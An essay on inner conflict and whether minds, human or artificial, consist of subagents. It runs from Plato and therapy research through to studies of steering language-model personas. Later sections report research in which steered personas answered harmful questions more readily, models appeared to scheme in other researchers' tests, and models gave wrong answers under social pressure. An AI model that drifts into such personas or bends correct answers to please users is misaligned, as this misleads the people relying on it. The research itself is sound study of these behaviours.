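Suppose, for example, that Alice wants to be successful but can judge her success only by how successful she feels. She doesn't apply to a prestigious university because a rejection would hurt, and instead chooses a worse one that is certain to accept her. Now suppose she also wants a friend to think she is successful, and the friend would despise her for not trying. If one of these two goals, chosen at random, determines each action, she will sometimes apply to the prestigious university, which makes her less consistent but more successful in reality.

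Suppose Alice has a 30% chance of a place at the prestigious university, which would add 10 to her feeling of success, while a rejection would subtract 6. Applying scores −1.2 on that measure. Suppose it scores +3 on her measure of what her friend thinks. If she acts on one measure drawn at random, she applies half the time. If she averages the two, applying scores +0.9 and she always does it. In this case she benefits from having two measures, but the inconsistency of choosing between them at random makes her worse off.

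Drawing has an advantage over averaging when Alice can cheat. Suppose she could avoid every test of her ability and convince herself that she is a genius. She would feel 100 points more successful, and her friend's opinion of her would fall by 5, for an average change of +47.5. Alice will therefore always choose the delusion if she averages the two measures, but only half the time if she draws one of them at random. If a fall in either measure vetoes an option, she will never choose the delusion, but she will also never apply to the prestigious university.

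One reader objected that people often fool themselves, and that those who don't fool themselves care about "the real thing". Vazquez Nuñez agreed that self-deception is the default and said the puzzle is why people don't keep deceiving themselves until it kills them. Conflicting goals could be part of the answer, provided they go wrong in different places. If Alice's friend also believed she was a genius, neither measure would give her any reason to take the entrance exam.

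## What inner conflict is

Alice wants to sit the entrance exam and also wants to avoid it. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato argued that this is possible only if the soul has parts. His example is a man who is thirsty but refuses to drink, as a patient might if he knew it would harm him.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some people want a drink and refuse it at the same moment.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like pulling it closer and pushing it away.
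3. One thing can't do opposites at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object.
4. So whatever in the man wants the drink is different from whatever in him refuses it.

Plato calls the first of these appetite and the second reason. He uses the story of Leontius to argue for a third part, spirit. Leontius noticed some corpses lying near an executioner and longed to look, but was disgusted with himself. He covered his face for a while, then ran over and angrily told his eyes to enjoy the sight. Because he was angry with his own appetite, Plato concludes that the anger came from another part. Plato also rules out reason as the source, because small children have plenty of anger before they can reason.

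### Plato's premises

The Stoics rejected the first premise. Plutarch reports their view that a conflicted person has one mind, which switches between two judgements too fast for him to notice. Introspection can't refute this, because a mind that switched ten times a second might feel just like a mind that wanted both things at once.

The second premise is doubtful too. Drinking and not drinking are opposites, but wanting to drink and wanting not to drink may be more like two forces acting on one object, as when the wind pushes a boat north while the current pushes it south. Plato could reply that the wind and the current are two different things, which is all he needs. That is a good reply, but it gives him two sources of motivation rather than two agents, because a source of motivation, like the wind or the current, need not have a plan.

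Nobody is likely to deny the third premise, but the phrase "in the same respect" leaves room for an objection. Plato himself mentions a spinning top, whose axis stays still while its rim goes round, and we can explain that without dividing the top in two. Perhaps the man wants the drink because it is wet and refuses it because it is harmful. Plato tries to rule this out by insisting that thirst is a desire for drink as such, not for good drink. Even if he is right about thirst, the man still refuses the drink because it is harmful, so the two respects could belong to the drink rather than to the man.

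The argument could also imply far too many parts. Suppose a man craves prawns but feels sick at the thought of them because a bad one once poisoned him. Both feelings are appetites, so appetite has to be split. If he has promised one friend that he will attend a wedding and another that he will stay away, reason has to be split as well. Ten motives that can each conflict with all the others would give him ten parts.

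Some of these cases are easy to exclude. A man who is thirsty but too tired to get up doesn't want not to drink. He wants to stay in bed, and the water happens to be in the kitchen. That reply doesn't help with the prawns. Plato could count only those clashes in which one motive passes judgement on another, as Leontius's anger did, but then this extra rule would be determining the number of parts, and the argument from opposites doesn't supply it. (Plato may not have minded. In Book IX he compares appetite to a beast with many heads.)

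### Eric, who can't say no

Philosophers call acting against your own better judgement weakness of will, or *akrasia* in Greek. Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, starts from the fact that people often correct their behaviour easily. If someone shows you a quicker order for your chores, you will probably just adopt it. So a theory of weakness of will has to explain why this correction sometimes fails.

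According to Sotala, people change when the mind as a whole considers a new behaviour sufficiently likely to be better, no heavily weighted subagent is blocking it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it out. The blocking subagents are usually "protectors", which keep people out of situations that once went very badly.

Eric grew up in a home where disagreeing with people was unsafe, so he developed a protector that makes him agree to everything. As an adult he promises far too much, but saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for something. When they ask him anyway, a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises, and people gradually stop asking. Each later protector solves a problem that the previous one caused, even though Eric looks hopeless at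 running his life.

The third layer is the least convincing. A man who takes on too much work and avoids his friends is likely to end up exhausted and depressed, whether or not any part of him finds that useful. Eric's history gives us no reason to prefer the protector account to this more ordinary one, unless his mood lifts as soon as people stop making requests.

Sotala explains the mechanism with a model from the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and his colleagues. Different brain systems send bids for and against actions to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select movements. A strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action wins. Sotala imagines a diner at a restaurant in Jurassic Park whose hunger suppresses any urge to run, until two velociraptors come through the window and the threat system outbids hunger. A habit of checking your phone can win in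 the same way. Years of small rewards have strengthened its bid, and stress strengthens it further, because people under stress rely more on habit.

The basal ganglia have to choose between competing actions regardless of what is bidding for them. A bid could come from a subagent with a plan or from a reflex, and the model works whether there are three bidders or three hundred.

Sotala concludes that people fail to change because some of their subsystems remain unconvinced, so the mind's overall judgement still favours the old behaviour. This leaves almost no room for weakness of will. A smoker who lights up after swearing not to would be following his mind's overall judgement, and only the part of him that swore would disagree. "Unconvinced" is also a strange word for a craving, since reading about lung cancer won't remove one. Sotala is more convincing about which changes are hard. People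 have tasted cake many times, but they have only read about its effect on their arteries. Remote and second-hand benefits motivate people weakly, though any theory of learning would predict that.

A finite model can also explain hesitation. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (Sotala, 2019) describes an imaginary robot whose subagents vote on what enters its consciousness. At each step one proposal gets in at random, with a probability proportional to its votes, and the robot acts only on an intention that stays there for several steps. Suppose Bob works this way, acts once an intention has stayed for five steps in a row, and has subagents that vote only for eating the chicken or refusing it. If the votes split evenly, he takes 31 steps on average to act. If they split 90 to 10, he takes 7. The majority option also wins more often than its share of the votes, so with 60% of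 the votes for eating, he would eat the chicken at 84% of dinners.

### Talking to the parts

Sotala used the robot to make sense of Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which clients talk to their parts. Extreme parts come in three kinds. "Exiles" hold painful memories, "managers" arrange a person's life so that nothing sets off those memories, and "firefighters" suppress or drown out the pain when something does. If romantic rejection once hurt a man badly, a manager may stop him from asking anyone out. If he asks anyway and is rejected, a firefighter may get him drunk.

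The aim is to show the exile that the danger is over. To do this, the client is supposed to be in "Self", a calm and curious state that the therapy treats as his true centre. Sotala interprets Self more simply, as how a mind works when no part is overriding the others. He also says that his own parts feel more like bodily sensations and fragments of desire than like people.

Controlled trials offer modest support for internal family systems therapy and hardly any for its picture of the mind. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to a programme based on the therapy or to a nature-based stress reduction programme, each with 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant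 difference between them, although patients in the therapy-based programme attended more sessions and liked them better. With 30 patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation. According to IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the non-profit partner of the organisation that trains the therapists funded the trial, but the researchers worked independently.

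Haddock, Weiler and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression*, found much the same in 37 female students, whose depression declined about as much with this therapy as with cognitive behavioural or interpersonal therapy. Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, compared 39 patients with rheumatoid arthritis who had nine months of group therapy with 40 who received leaflets by post. The therapy group had less pain and better physical function at the end, and less joint pain and depression a year later, but no lasting improvement in anxiety or in the disease itself. These results are more favourable, but nine months of company and attention might have produced the same benefits.

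Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, call the evidence base strikingly small for a therapy three decades old. They counted 45,764 therapists who mentioned the therapy in one online directory. They worry that dividing the self could harm patients who already struggle to tell what is real, but this worry rests largely on clinical observation and is more a reason for caution than a finding.

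If a treatment without parts works about as well, patients don't need to believe in parts to recover. Researchers sometimes describe parts loosely anyway. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) defines them as self-organizing patterns that show up in feelings, thoughts, sensations and behaviour, which would fit Pope's dense regions very well. The study had 30 patients and no comparison group. Larger gains in self-compassion and in the ability to step back from a thought were associated with larger falls in symptoms.

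One writer who gave up subagent theories kept something much like the therapist's characters. From the age of about ten to thirty, he felt like a rider on an elephant that wouldn't go where he wanted. He now thinks of his mind as a single box of gears, where the gears are preferences that sometimes mesh and sometimes grind. He suggests that a subagent is like a theatrical mask, which limits what an actor can express and so lets him express preferences that his other preferences usually override. He also compares subagents to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' orbits. In his view, subagents give correct predictions and are easier to use than the full theory, but he doesn't think they exist.

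### Two peaks or one broad hump

In the continuous model, we can measure something like the metaphorical grinding of gears by how often two tendencies drawn at random from the same person disagree. The Bob with two narrow peaks and the Bob with one broad hump both refuse the chicken at about 40% of dinners, so in either Bob, two random tendencies disagree about dinner about 48% of the time.

The disagreements are much stronger in the Bob with two peaks, who is torn, than in the Bob with the hump, who is merely undecided. If we measure the strength of a preference by the gap between the utilities of refusing and eating, a tendency at position *x* has a preference of strength |2*x* − 1|. The average strength is 0.60 with two peaks and 0.33 with the hump.

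Context can start a conflict without adding any new tendencies. In *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, Vazquez Nuñez suggests that the situation determines, fairly predictably, how much confidence a preference gets. If the animal peak has 95% of Bob's weight in the supermarket but only 40% at his mother's table, two randomly chosen tendencies will disagree less than 10% of the time in the supermarket and 48% of the time at the table.

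However, for Bob to feel torn, his tendencies have to affect one another before he acts. A distribution with two peaks isn't enough, since a bag of red and blue marbles also has two peaks but involves no conflict. If Bob draws one tendency each Christmas and it settles the matter, he might eat one year and refuse the next, content both times. If he averages his tendencies, he has one set of preferences and acts on them. His tendencies might affect one another if, for example, he drew many of them in quick succession and kept a running score, which would also fit the Stoic view.

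### A near tie

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff published the drift-diffusion model in 1978 to explain how quickly and accurately people recognise things they have memorised, and researchers later applied it to choices between foods. In the model, a running score starts at zero. Evidence for one option raises it, evidence for the other lowers it, and random noise constantly shifts it. The person chooses an option when the score reaches that option's threshold.

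Let *v* be the drift, which is how fast the score moves on average towards the better-supported option. The thresholds are at *a* and −*a*, and *s* is the strength of the noise. The probability of choosing the better-supported option is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

and the mean decision time is

T = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is a function that roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. As the drift approaches zero, the decision time approaches a²/s². With *a* = 2 and *s* = 1, and with time in seconds, the formulas give:

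| Drift | Chooses the better-supported option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 4.0 s |
| 0.1 | 60% | 3.9 s |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 s |
| 1 | 98% | 1.9 s |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.0 s |

On this account, inner conflict is a near tie between options, not a disagreement between subagents. Bob hesitates because the score takes a long time to reach either threshold, and his choice varies from year to year because noise can change the outcome of a close decision. He can be more careful by doubling the thresholds. When the drift is 0.1, this raises his chance of picking the better-supported option from 60% to 69%, but he then needs about 15 seconds to decide, a delay his mother may notice.

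The model is continuous in a different sense from Pope's. Its single score changes continuously as evidence accumulates, and its formulas don't include a population of agents. The noise could come from a stream of different tendencies, unreliable neurons, or wandering attention. In a 2010 study, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel tracked the eyes of 39 students choosing between snacks. Their best-fitting model gave the snack a student wasn't looking at only about a third of its usual weight. Similarly, Bob might eat the chicken because his mother's face holds his attention more than a bird that isn't there.

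If we do make the noise out of Bob's tendencies, each draw adds its preference for eating or refusing to the score. With thresholds at 4 and −4, the torn Bob decides after roughly 30 draws and the undecided Bob after roughly 40. Oddly, the Bob with the deeper conflict decides sooner, because strong tendencies move the score further in either direction. He is also less consistent, eating at roughly 94% of dinners, compared with 99% for the undecided Bob.

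### Hesitation, guilt and making amends

We can therefore infer little about what kind of mind Bob has from his hesitation, because a committee with evenly split votes and a single score with hardly any drift both produce slow decisions.

People can also hesitate without being in conflict. Someone may spend a minute choosing between two biscuits without feeling any anguish. A defender of the near-tie account could reply that anguish is a near tie with high stakes. But a small incentive should be enough to break a near tie. If an offer of £10 raised the drift towards eating from 0 to 0.5, Bob would eat 88% of the time instead of half the time. If £10 makes no difference to him, whether his family offers it for eating or for not eating, something other than a near tie is keeping him stuck, unless the stakes are so high that £10 barely matters.

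People can feel guilty about a decision they made without hesitation. Suppose a woman misses lunch with a friend because she is driving an injured stranger to hospital. She never doubted what to do, but she may still feel bad about the friend and buy him lunch the next week. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that someone who drops one of two conflicting beliefs has nothing left to regret, but someone who rightly overrides an obligation may still feel bad about breaking it. The drift-diffusion model can't represent this feeling, because the decision ends when the score reaches a threshold. It might explain why Bob doubts a close decision, but not why he feels guilty about the bird in particular.

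The finite account attributes Bob's guilt to the subagent that lost, while the continuous account can explain it by the change of context. At the table, 60% of his weight favoured eating, but when he is back in the supermarket, 95% of it disapproves of what he did. His guilt about the chicken should then be worse in January than on Christmas Day, while his guilt about his mother should be worst when she is in the room. That fits the original story, in which he is helpful for the rest of the visit but gives to charity afterwards. A finite model makes the same prediction if the subagents' strength depends on context, so the timing doesn't help us choose between the two models.

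Vazquez Nuñez thinks Bob's preferences should be treated as competing agents because of what Bob does next. Guilt about whichever preference lost stays on his mind and drives him to satisfy that preference in some other way. Preferences that are often on his mind have more power over what he does, so Vazquez Nuñez interprets the guilt as the losing preference's attempt to gain power. This looks more like politics than like processes that switch on in certain surroundings. Bob could also end the struggle by demoting the losing preference. For example, he might decide that his family are disappointing non-vegans anyway, and his guilt about them would fade without any amends.

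Making amends doesn't require two parties, though this account describes a bad Christmas well. A man who overspends on rent one month may spend less on food the next, and nobody concludes that he has a separate subagent for each. If Bob cares about both animals and his mother, and has just neglected one of them, it makes sense for him to attend to that one next. Vazquez Nuñez also notes that readers who favour active inference can restate the guilt as prediction error. Guilt in that sense doesn't require two parties any more than feeling cold does.

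A struggle for power should produce different behaviour. Suppose that after eating the chicken, Bob pays for a framed certificate of veganism and hangs it in his mother's dining room. The next year he refuses the chicken, feels terrible, and promises her in writing that he will always eat whatever she cooks. The two commitments cancel out, so he has wasted money and effort. Two subagents trying to limit each other's power might act this way, though a single agent with steady preferences wouldn't. A continuous model could produce the same behaviour if each dinner shifted his weights far enough, so the behaviour wouldn't prove that he had exactly two subagents.

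### Two systems or one signal

Brain scans once seemed to show the two sides directly. In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. The certificates were worth $5 to $40 and were available the same day or up to six weeks later. Several regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active whatever the delays. When a certificate was available that day, these areas were relatively more active if the person chose to wait.

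McClure and his colleagues concluded that an impatient system values immediate rewards while a more patient one values rewards at any delay. In 2007 they found a similar pattern in thirsty volunteers who chose between squirts of juice or water.

There was another possible explanation. People value a reward more when they can have it today, so any region that tracks how much people value the options will be more active when one of them is immediate. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007 with about a dozen people. Each of them chose repeatedly between $20 now and a larger sum after a delay of between six hours and six months. From the choices, Kable and Glimcher estimated how steeply each person discounted the future, using the formula

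V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay in days and *k* is the person's impatience. For someone with a *k* of 0.01, $40 in 100 days is worth $20 now. For someone with a *k* of 0.05, it is worth less than $7.

The $20 never changed, so a system that responded only to immediate rewards should have been about equally active throughout. Instead, activity in the supposedly impatient regions rose and fell with how much the person in the scanner valued the delayed sum. As the delay grew, this activity declined quickly in impatient people and slowly in patient ones. In a 2010 follow-up, Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these regions didn't depend on whether an immediate reward was on offer. In 2013, Bartra, McGuire and Kable combined 206 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part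 of the frontal lobes, tracked value for many kinds of reward.

This is strong evidence against one particular pair of subagents but much weaker evidence against subagents in general, because a single signal can add up many contributions, just as a market with many traders has one price for gold. Each point in one of these scans also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the scans could look the same whether the underlying system is a finite set of subagents or a continuum.

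Later experiments suggest that self-control changes what goes into the total. In a 2009 study, Hare, Camerer and Rangel scanned the brains of 37 dieters as they decided which foods to eat. In dieters who showed little self-control, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected only how tasty the food was. In those who showed more, it also reflected how healthy the food was. An area at the side of their prefrontal cortex was also more active when they turned down something tasty but unhealthy.

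In 2010, Bernd Figner and his colleagues came closer to the test that the pizza eater needed, in which an experimenter disables one part and observes the effect. They used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side made people choose immediate money over larger, later sums more often, while disrupting the right side didn't. But when people rated how attractive the rewards were, one at a time, the pulses made no difference. If the pulses had disabled a patient subagent, people should have rated the delayed sums lower. Instead, it was as if the pulses had weakened people's ability to resist the immediate money.

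## What trained neural networks show

Artificial neural networks are much easier to study than the brain because researchers can record every activation, a number the network computes while it works. They can then change one activation and run the same case again with everything else held constant. When Figner and his colleagues disrupted a patch of cortex, they could not see exactly what the magnetic pulses did.

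We can test both the subagent model and the continuous model on trained neural networks. If a network has separable parts, removing one should remove one goal and leave the others working. If the number of parts is also definite, different methods of counting them should give the same result. If the network's tendencies form a continuum, we should be able to mix two of them in any proportion and get behaviour in between.

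### A learner built from modules

A network's parts are easiest to find when somebody built it in pieces. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of simulated learner on a grid with four resources, which we can think of as food, water, warmth and salt. Each learner had four internal levels that fell slightly with every step and rose when it stood near the right resource. It had to keep all four levels at 5.

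One kind of learner was a single network with one reward that combined the four needs. The other had four networks, each with a reward for one need. Each of the four scored every possible move, and the learner usually made the move with the highest total score. Both kinds of learner had about 1.09 million parameters.

The modular learner is close to Pope's imagined network of three specialised layers, because a reward for water never changes the food module. It also did better than the single network, which needed a long initial period of random moves to discover where things were. The modular learner did at least as well with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the water module determines where the agent goes, it takes the food module to places that module would never have explored.

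From halfway through each run, they held one of the four levels at 20. The modular learners kept the other three levels near 5. The single networks lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

This looks like a successful removal test, in which one need breaks down and the rest carry on. But much of the difference may come from the formula for the single network's reward. That reward was the fall in

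D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each *d* is the distance of one level from 5. If three levels are correct and the learner fixes an error of 1 in the other, it earns a reward of 1. But with one level stuck at 20, its distance is 15, and fixing the same error earns only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The single network had therefore lost nearly all its incentive to look after the other three needs. Separate modules avoid this problem, but so would a single network whose reward was the sum of the four modules' rewards.

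The fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in various environments and that modular learners coped well as the number of needs grew. It suggests that this may be why people have long described themselves as having several selves. The findings offer a reasonable argument for why evolution might have favoured separate modules, but they aren't evidence that training produces them, because the researchers built the modules into the learners.

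### A mouse and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network that nobody had designed to have separate parts. Pope's collaborator Alex Turner supervised the work. An earlier team had trained the network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

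Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the surroundings.

One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to walk round the walls. Shard theory's explanation is that nearby cheese activates the cheese shard, as the sweets aisle activates the sweet shard. However, the formula was still right 81.7% of the time without this distance, and a longer straight line made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese in only nine of 13 networks with different training corners.

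About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 maps of the maze, called channels, and 11 of these track the cheese. Replacing the 11 maps with those from another maze changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but only 11% of the time if it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze.

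To weaken the pull of the cheese, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network was running made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to head there. When they made both changes at once, they were surprised to get both effects without interference.

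This is decent early evidence that a trained network can have goals that researchers can influence separately. It is weaker evidence that they removed a goal, because subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If Bob's mother hid the chicken, he wouldn't eat it, but she wouldn't have removed the part of him that wants to please her. A better test would leave the mouse able to find the cheese but not inclined to go there.

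The vectors didn't adjust the mouse's goals in both directions either. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more drawn to cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less drawn to the corner. The team also hadn't found everything in the network that drew the mouse to cheese, since moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels did. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed. A goal like that is hard to remove, and counting the places where it appears wouldn't tell us how many goals the network has.

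### From cheese to character

Researchers have since edited the characters of language models in much the same way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method by Chen and colleagues for finding "persona vectors". The method starts from a description of a trait, such as rudeness, and compares the model's average activations when it shows the trait with those when it doesn't:

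v = average with the trait − average without it

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activations while it generates text makes the text ruder, and subtracting one makes it more polite. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations extend in the direction of *v*. They can combine traits by adding several vectors. One team made ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality scales.

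We can add any amount of *v*, as in Pope's continuum, but finding *v* doesn't show that the model's own settings are continuous. The method would find a direction even if the model had only two settings, rude and polite, because subtracting one average from another always gives a direction. For example, subtracting the average position of Londoners from that of New Yorkers gives a direction across the Atlantic, even though hardly anybody lives between the two cities.

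In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three language models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which these averages differed most.

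Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation was almost the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and hermits were at one end. Reviewers and consultants were at the other, along with the model's default character, the helpful "Assistant" that companies train it to play. Lu and colleagues call the line from the average role to the default character the Assistant Axis.

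### Clumps or a smooth cloud

A few useful axes are what we would expect from a short list of character types, because the centres of five separate clumps always fit into four dimensions and the centres of twenty fit into nineteen. A single smooth cloud could also have a few useful axes. Finding 4 or 19 axes therefore does not establish the number of parts or prove that characters vary smoothly.

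The averages hide more. A role halfway along the axis could consist of 1,200 middling answers or of 600 from each end.

The density of the map would also depend on the choice of roles, which Lu and colleagues listed with the help of another language model. If they had added fifty kinds of ghost, the map would have had a dense region of ghosts, but none of the three models would have been any more likely to act like one. Pope's distribution needs weights that reflect what the model tends to do, and a list of requested roles doesn't provide them.

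To test for clumps properly, we would have to plot individual answers from the model's ordinary use and group them by several methods, at several layers, with and without particular topics. Methods such as k-means, which Lu and colleagues used to sort users' messages by topic, wouldn't help because they find as many groups as the researcher asks for. If methods that choose the number themselves kept finding seven groups of answers, the model would probably have seven fairly distinct characters. If one found three and another thirty, we would have little reason to prefer either number.

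We could also look for intermediates by pushing a model gradually from one character towards another. Lu and colleagues did something similar with 50 roles that the models usually played while still identifying themselves as AIs. When they told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it gave its name as Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. With further steering, it claimed to be C-17, a coder who prayed to the god of the code.

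As the steering got stronger, more of the answers came from characters other than the Assistant. But a language model had sorted each answer into one of a few categories, so the total could rise steadily even if individual answers switched suddenly from one character to another. If, halfway between two characters, half the answers came from Qwen and half from Alex Carter, the model would resemble the Bob who draws one tendency for each dinner. If every answer came from someone who was a little unsure whether he had a childhood, the model would be more like the Bob who averages.

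Even a sudden switch wouldn't prove that there was a gap between the characters. Converting a language model's word scores into probabilities sharpens small differences. Suppose we steer a model in ten equal steps, and each step raises the score of "Alex" relative to "Qwen" by 1, from −5 to +5. If those are the only two names it might give, the probability of "Alex" is:

| Relative score of "Alex" | Probability |
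|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

The score rose evenly, but nearly half the change happened in two of the ten steps. Once the model has written "Alex", it will probably invent a career for him. A continuum inside a network can therefore produce behaviour that looks like a few separate characters. We would have to compare the activations with the answers to find out whether this has happened.

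The conversations Lu and colleagues simulated fit shard theory's emphasis on context better than they fit a struggle for power. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code, and drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. A subagent that had just gained control would presumably try to keep it past the next message.

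### Whether a direction is an agent

A direction can have a large effect on behaviour without being an agent. Wine can change what a person chooses to eat, and more wine can change it further, but wine has no goals. Similarly, a rudeness vector changes how the whole model represents outcomes and selects ways to reach them, but the vector does neither itself.

A character such as Alex Carter is a better candidate, as the rude butler was, but he is distinct from the axis, which is only a way of getting to him. Position on the axis doesn't determine the character. In one model, angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons were more willing to answer harmful questions.

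Lee, Kondor and Ngo's definition leads to a different answer because it counts any probability distribution over outcomes as an agent. Each strength of steering gives the model a slightly different distribution, so steering along one direction yields infinitely many agents. These form a continuous range of possible agents, which is probably the most literal version of Pope's idea that anyone can produce in a laboratory. Steering can turn the model into any of them, but that doesn't mean the unsteered model contains them all.

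Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift. Whenever a model's activations fell below a certain point on the Assistant Axis, they moved them back up to that point without changing them in other directions. In the two models they tested, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tried to change the model's character, while scores for mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence stayed about the same.

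This is the closest Lu and colleagues come to a removal test, and it suggests that a model's character is partly separable from its abilities. That fits a single planner that can serve different goals better than it fits subagents that each have their own planner. However, they tried many settings and chose one that did well on these same tests, so the separation may be less complete than it appears.

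### Voices in a chain of reasoning

Some language models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer. They seem to contain several people because this working is full of objections and second thoughts. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used 8,262 problems to compare two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that hadn't had the same training.

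DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective, after controlling for the length of the reasoning. Another language model, used as a judge, counted five voices in the reasoning on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical one that checked assumptions, and seven in an attempt to rewrite a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire.

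Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its counts of the speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can count the speakers in a real conversation, but not that it can tell a conversation from one person's thoughts. It might well find two speakers in a diary entry whose writer asks himself a question and then corrects himself.

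Kim and colleagues also experimented on a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that splits the model's activations into 32,768 features, and picked one that responds to words like "Oh!" in conversation. They then tested the model on combining given numbers to reach a target. When they strengthened the feature, the success rate rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's reasoning contained more questions, disagreement and checking of earlier steps. Steering the feature in the opposite direction reduced all three, but the success rate fell only to 23.8%.

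The dialogue therefore seems to help, or at least to accompany something that does. Small models also began to question themselves when they were rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, which suggests that training can produce the habit without any examples of it. But the feature works more like a general trigger for dialogue than like one of the voices. To show that a model contains a separate sceptic, researchers would have to suppress the sceptical voice and check that the others continued, then suppress one of the others and check that the sceptical voice continued. Until someone does this, the voices are evidence of how the models write rather than of separate parts inside them.

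### Saying London when you know it's Paris

*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) looked for weakness of will in language models. Yang asked them 132 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and kept the questions they answered correctly. He then asked each one again in different words, after an irrelevant passage, and with a temptation to answer wrongly. The temptation might be a remark that many people say London, a wrong option in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

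The figures below give the percentage of answers that stayed correct, across four ways of generating them:

| Model | Reworded | After a delay | With a temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |

Temptation affected all three models more often than rewording or delay did. The difference was substantial for Llama but only a few questions for Qwen, and in one comparison a single question. Yang calls the benchmark coarse and too easy, and the models were small even when he tested them. Larger models tended to be less affected by what "many people" said, but the results for the other temptations were mixed.

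Yang also asked 11 more powerful models whether scheming was the best course of action. All of them rejected it, although some had behaved as if they were scheming in other researchers' tests. He interprets this mismatch as weakness of will rather than a hidden plan.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt that such contradictions are *akrasia*. A model may give incompatible answers simply because it received different prompts. If it drops an answer when a user objects, it has given up the belief, whereas a weak-willed person still holds the belief he acts against. A man who says "London" because everyone around him does may have changed his mind or may just be polite.

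The Stoics would have claimed that Plato's thirsty man was switching between two judgements, but nobody could check. We might be able to check for this kind of switching in a language model. Suppose a model writes "London" as the capital of France after other people give that answer. If its activations still marked Paris as correct while it was writing "London", it would not simply have switched from one answer to the other. If researchers could then remove the influence of the other people's answers without affecting the model's information about France, they would have found two separable influences on its answer. The influence of the other people's answers might still be only a general tendency to agree with people.
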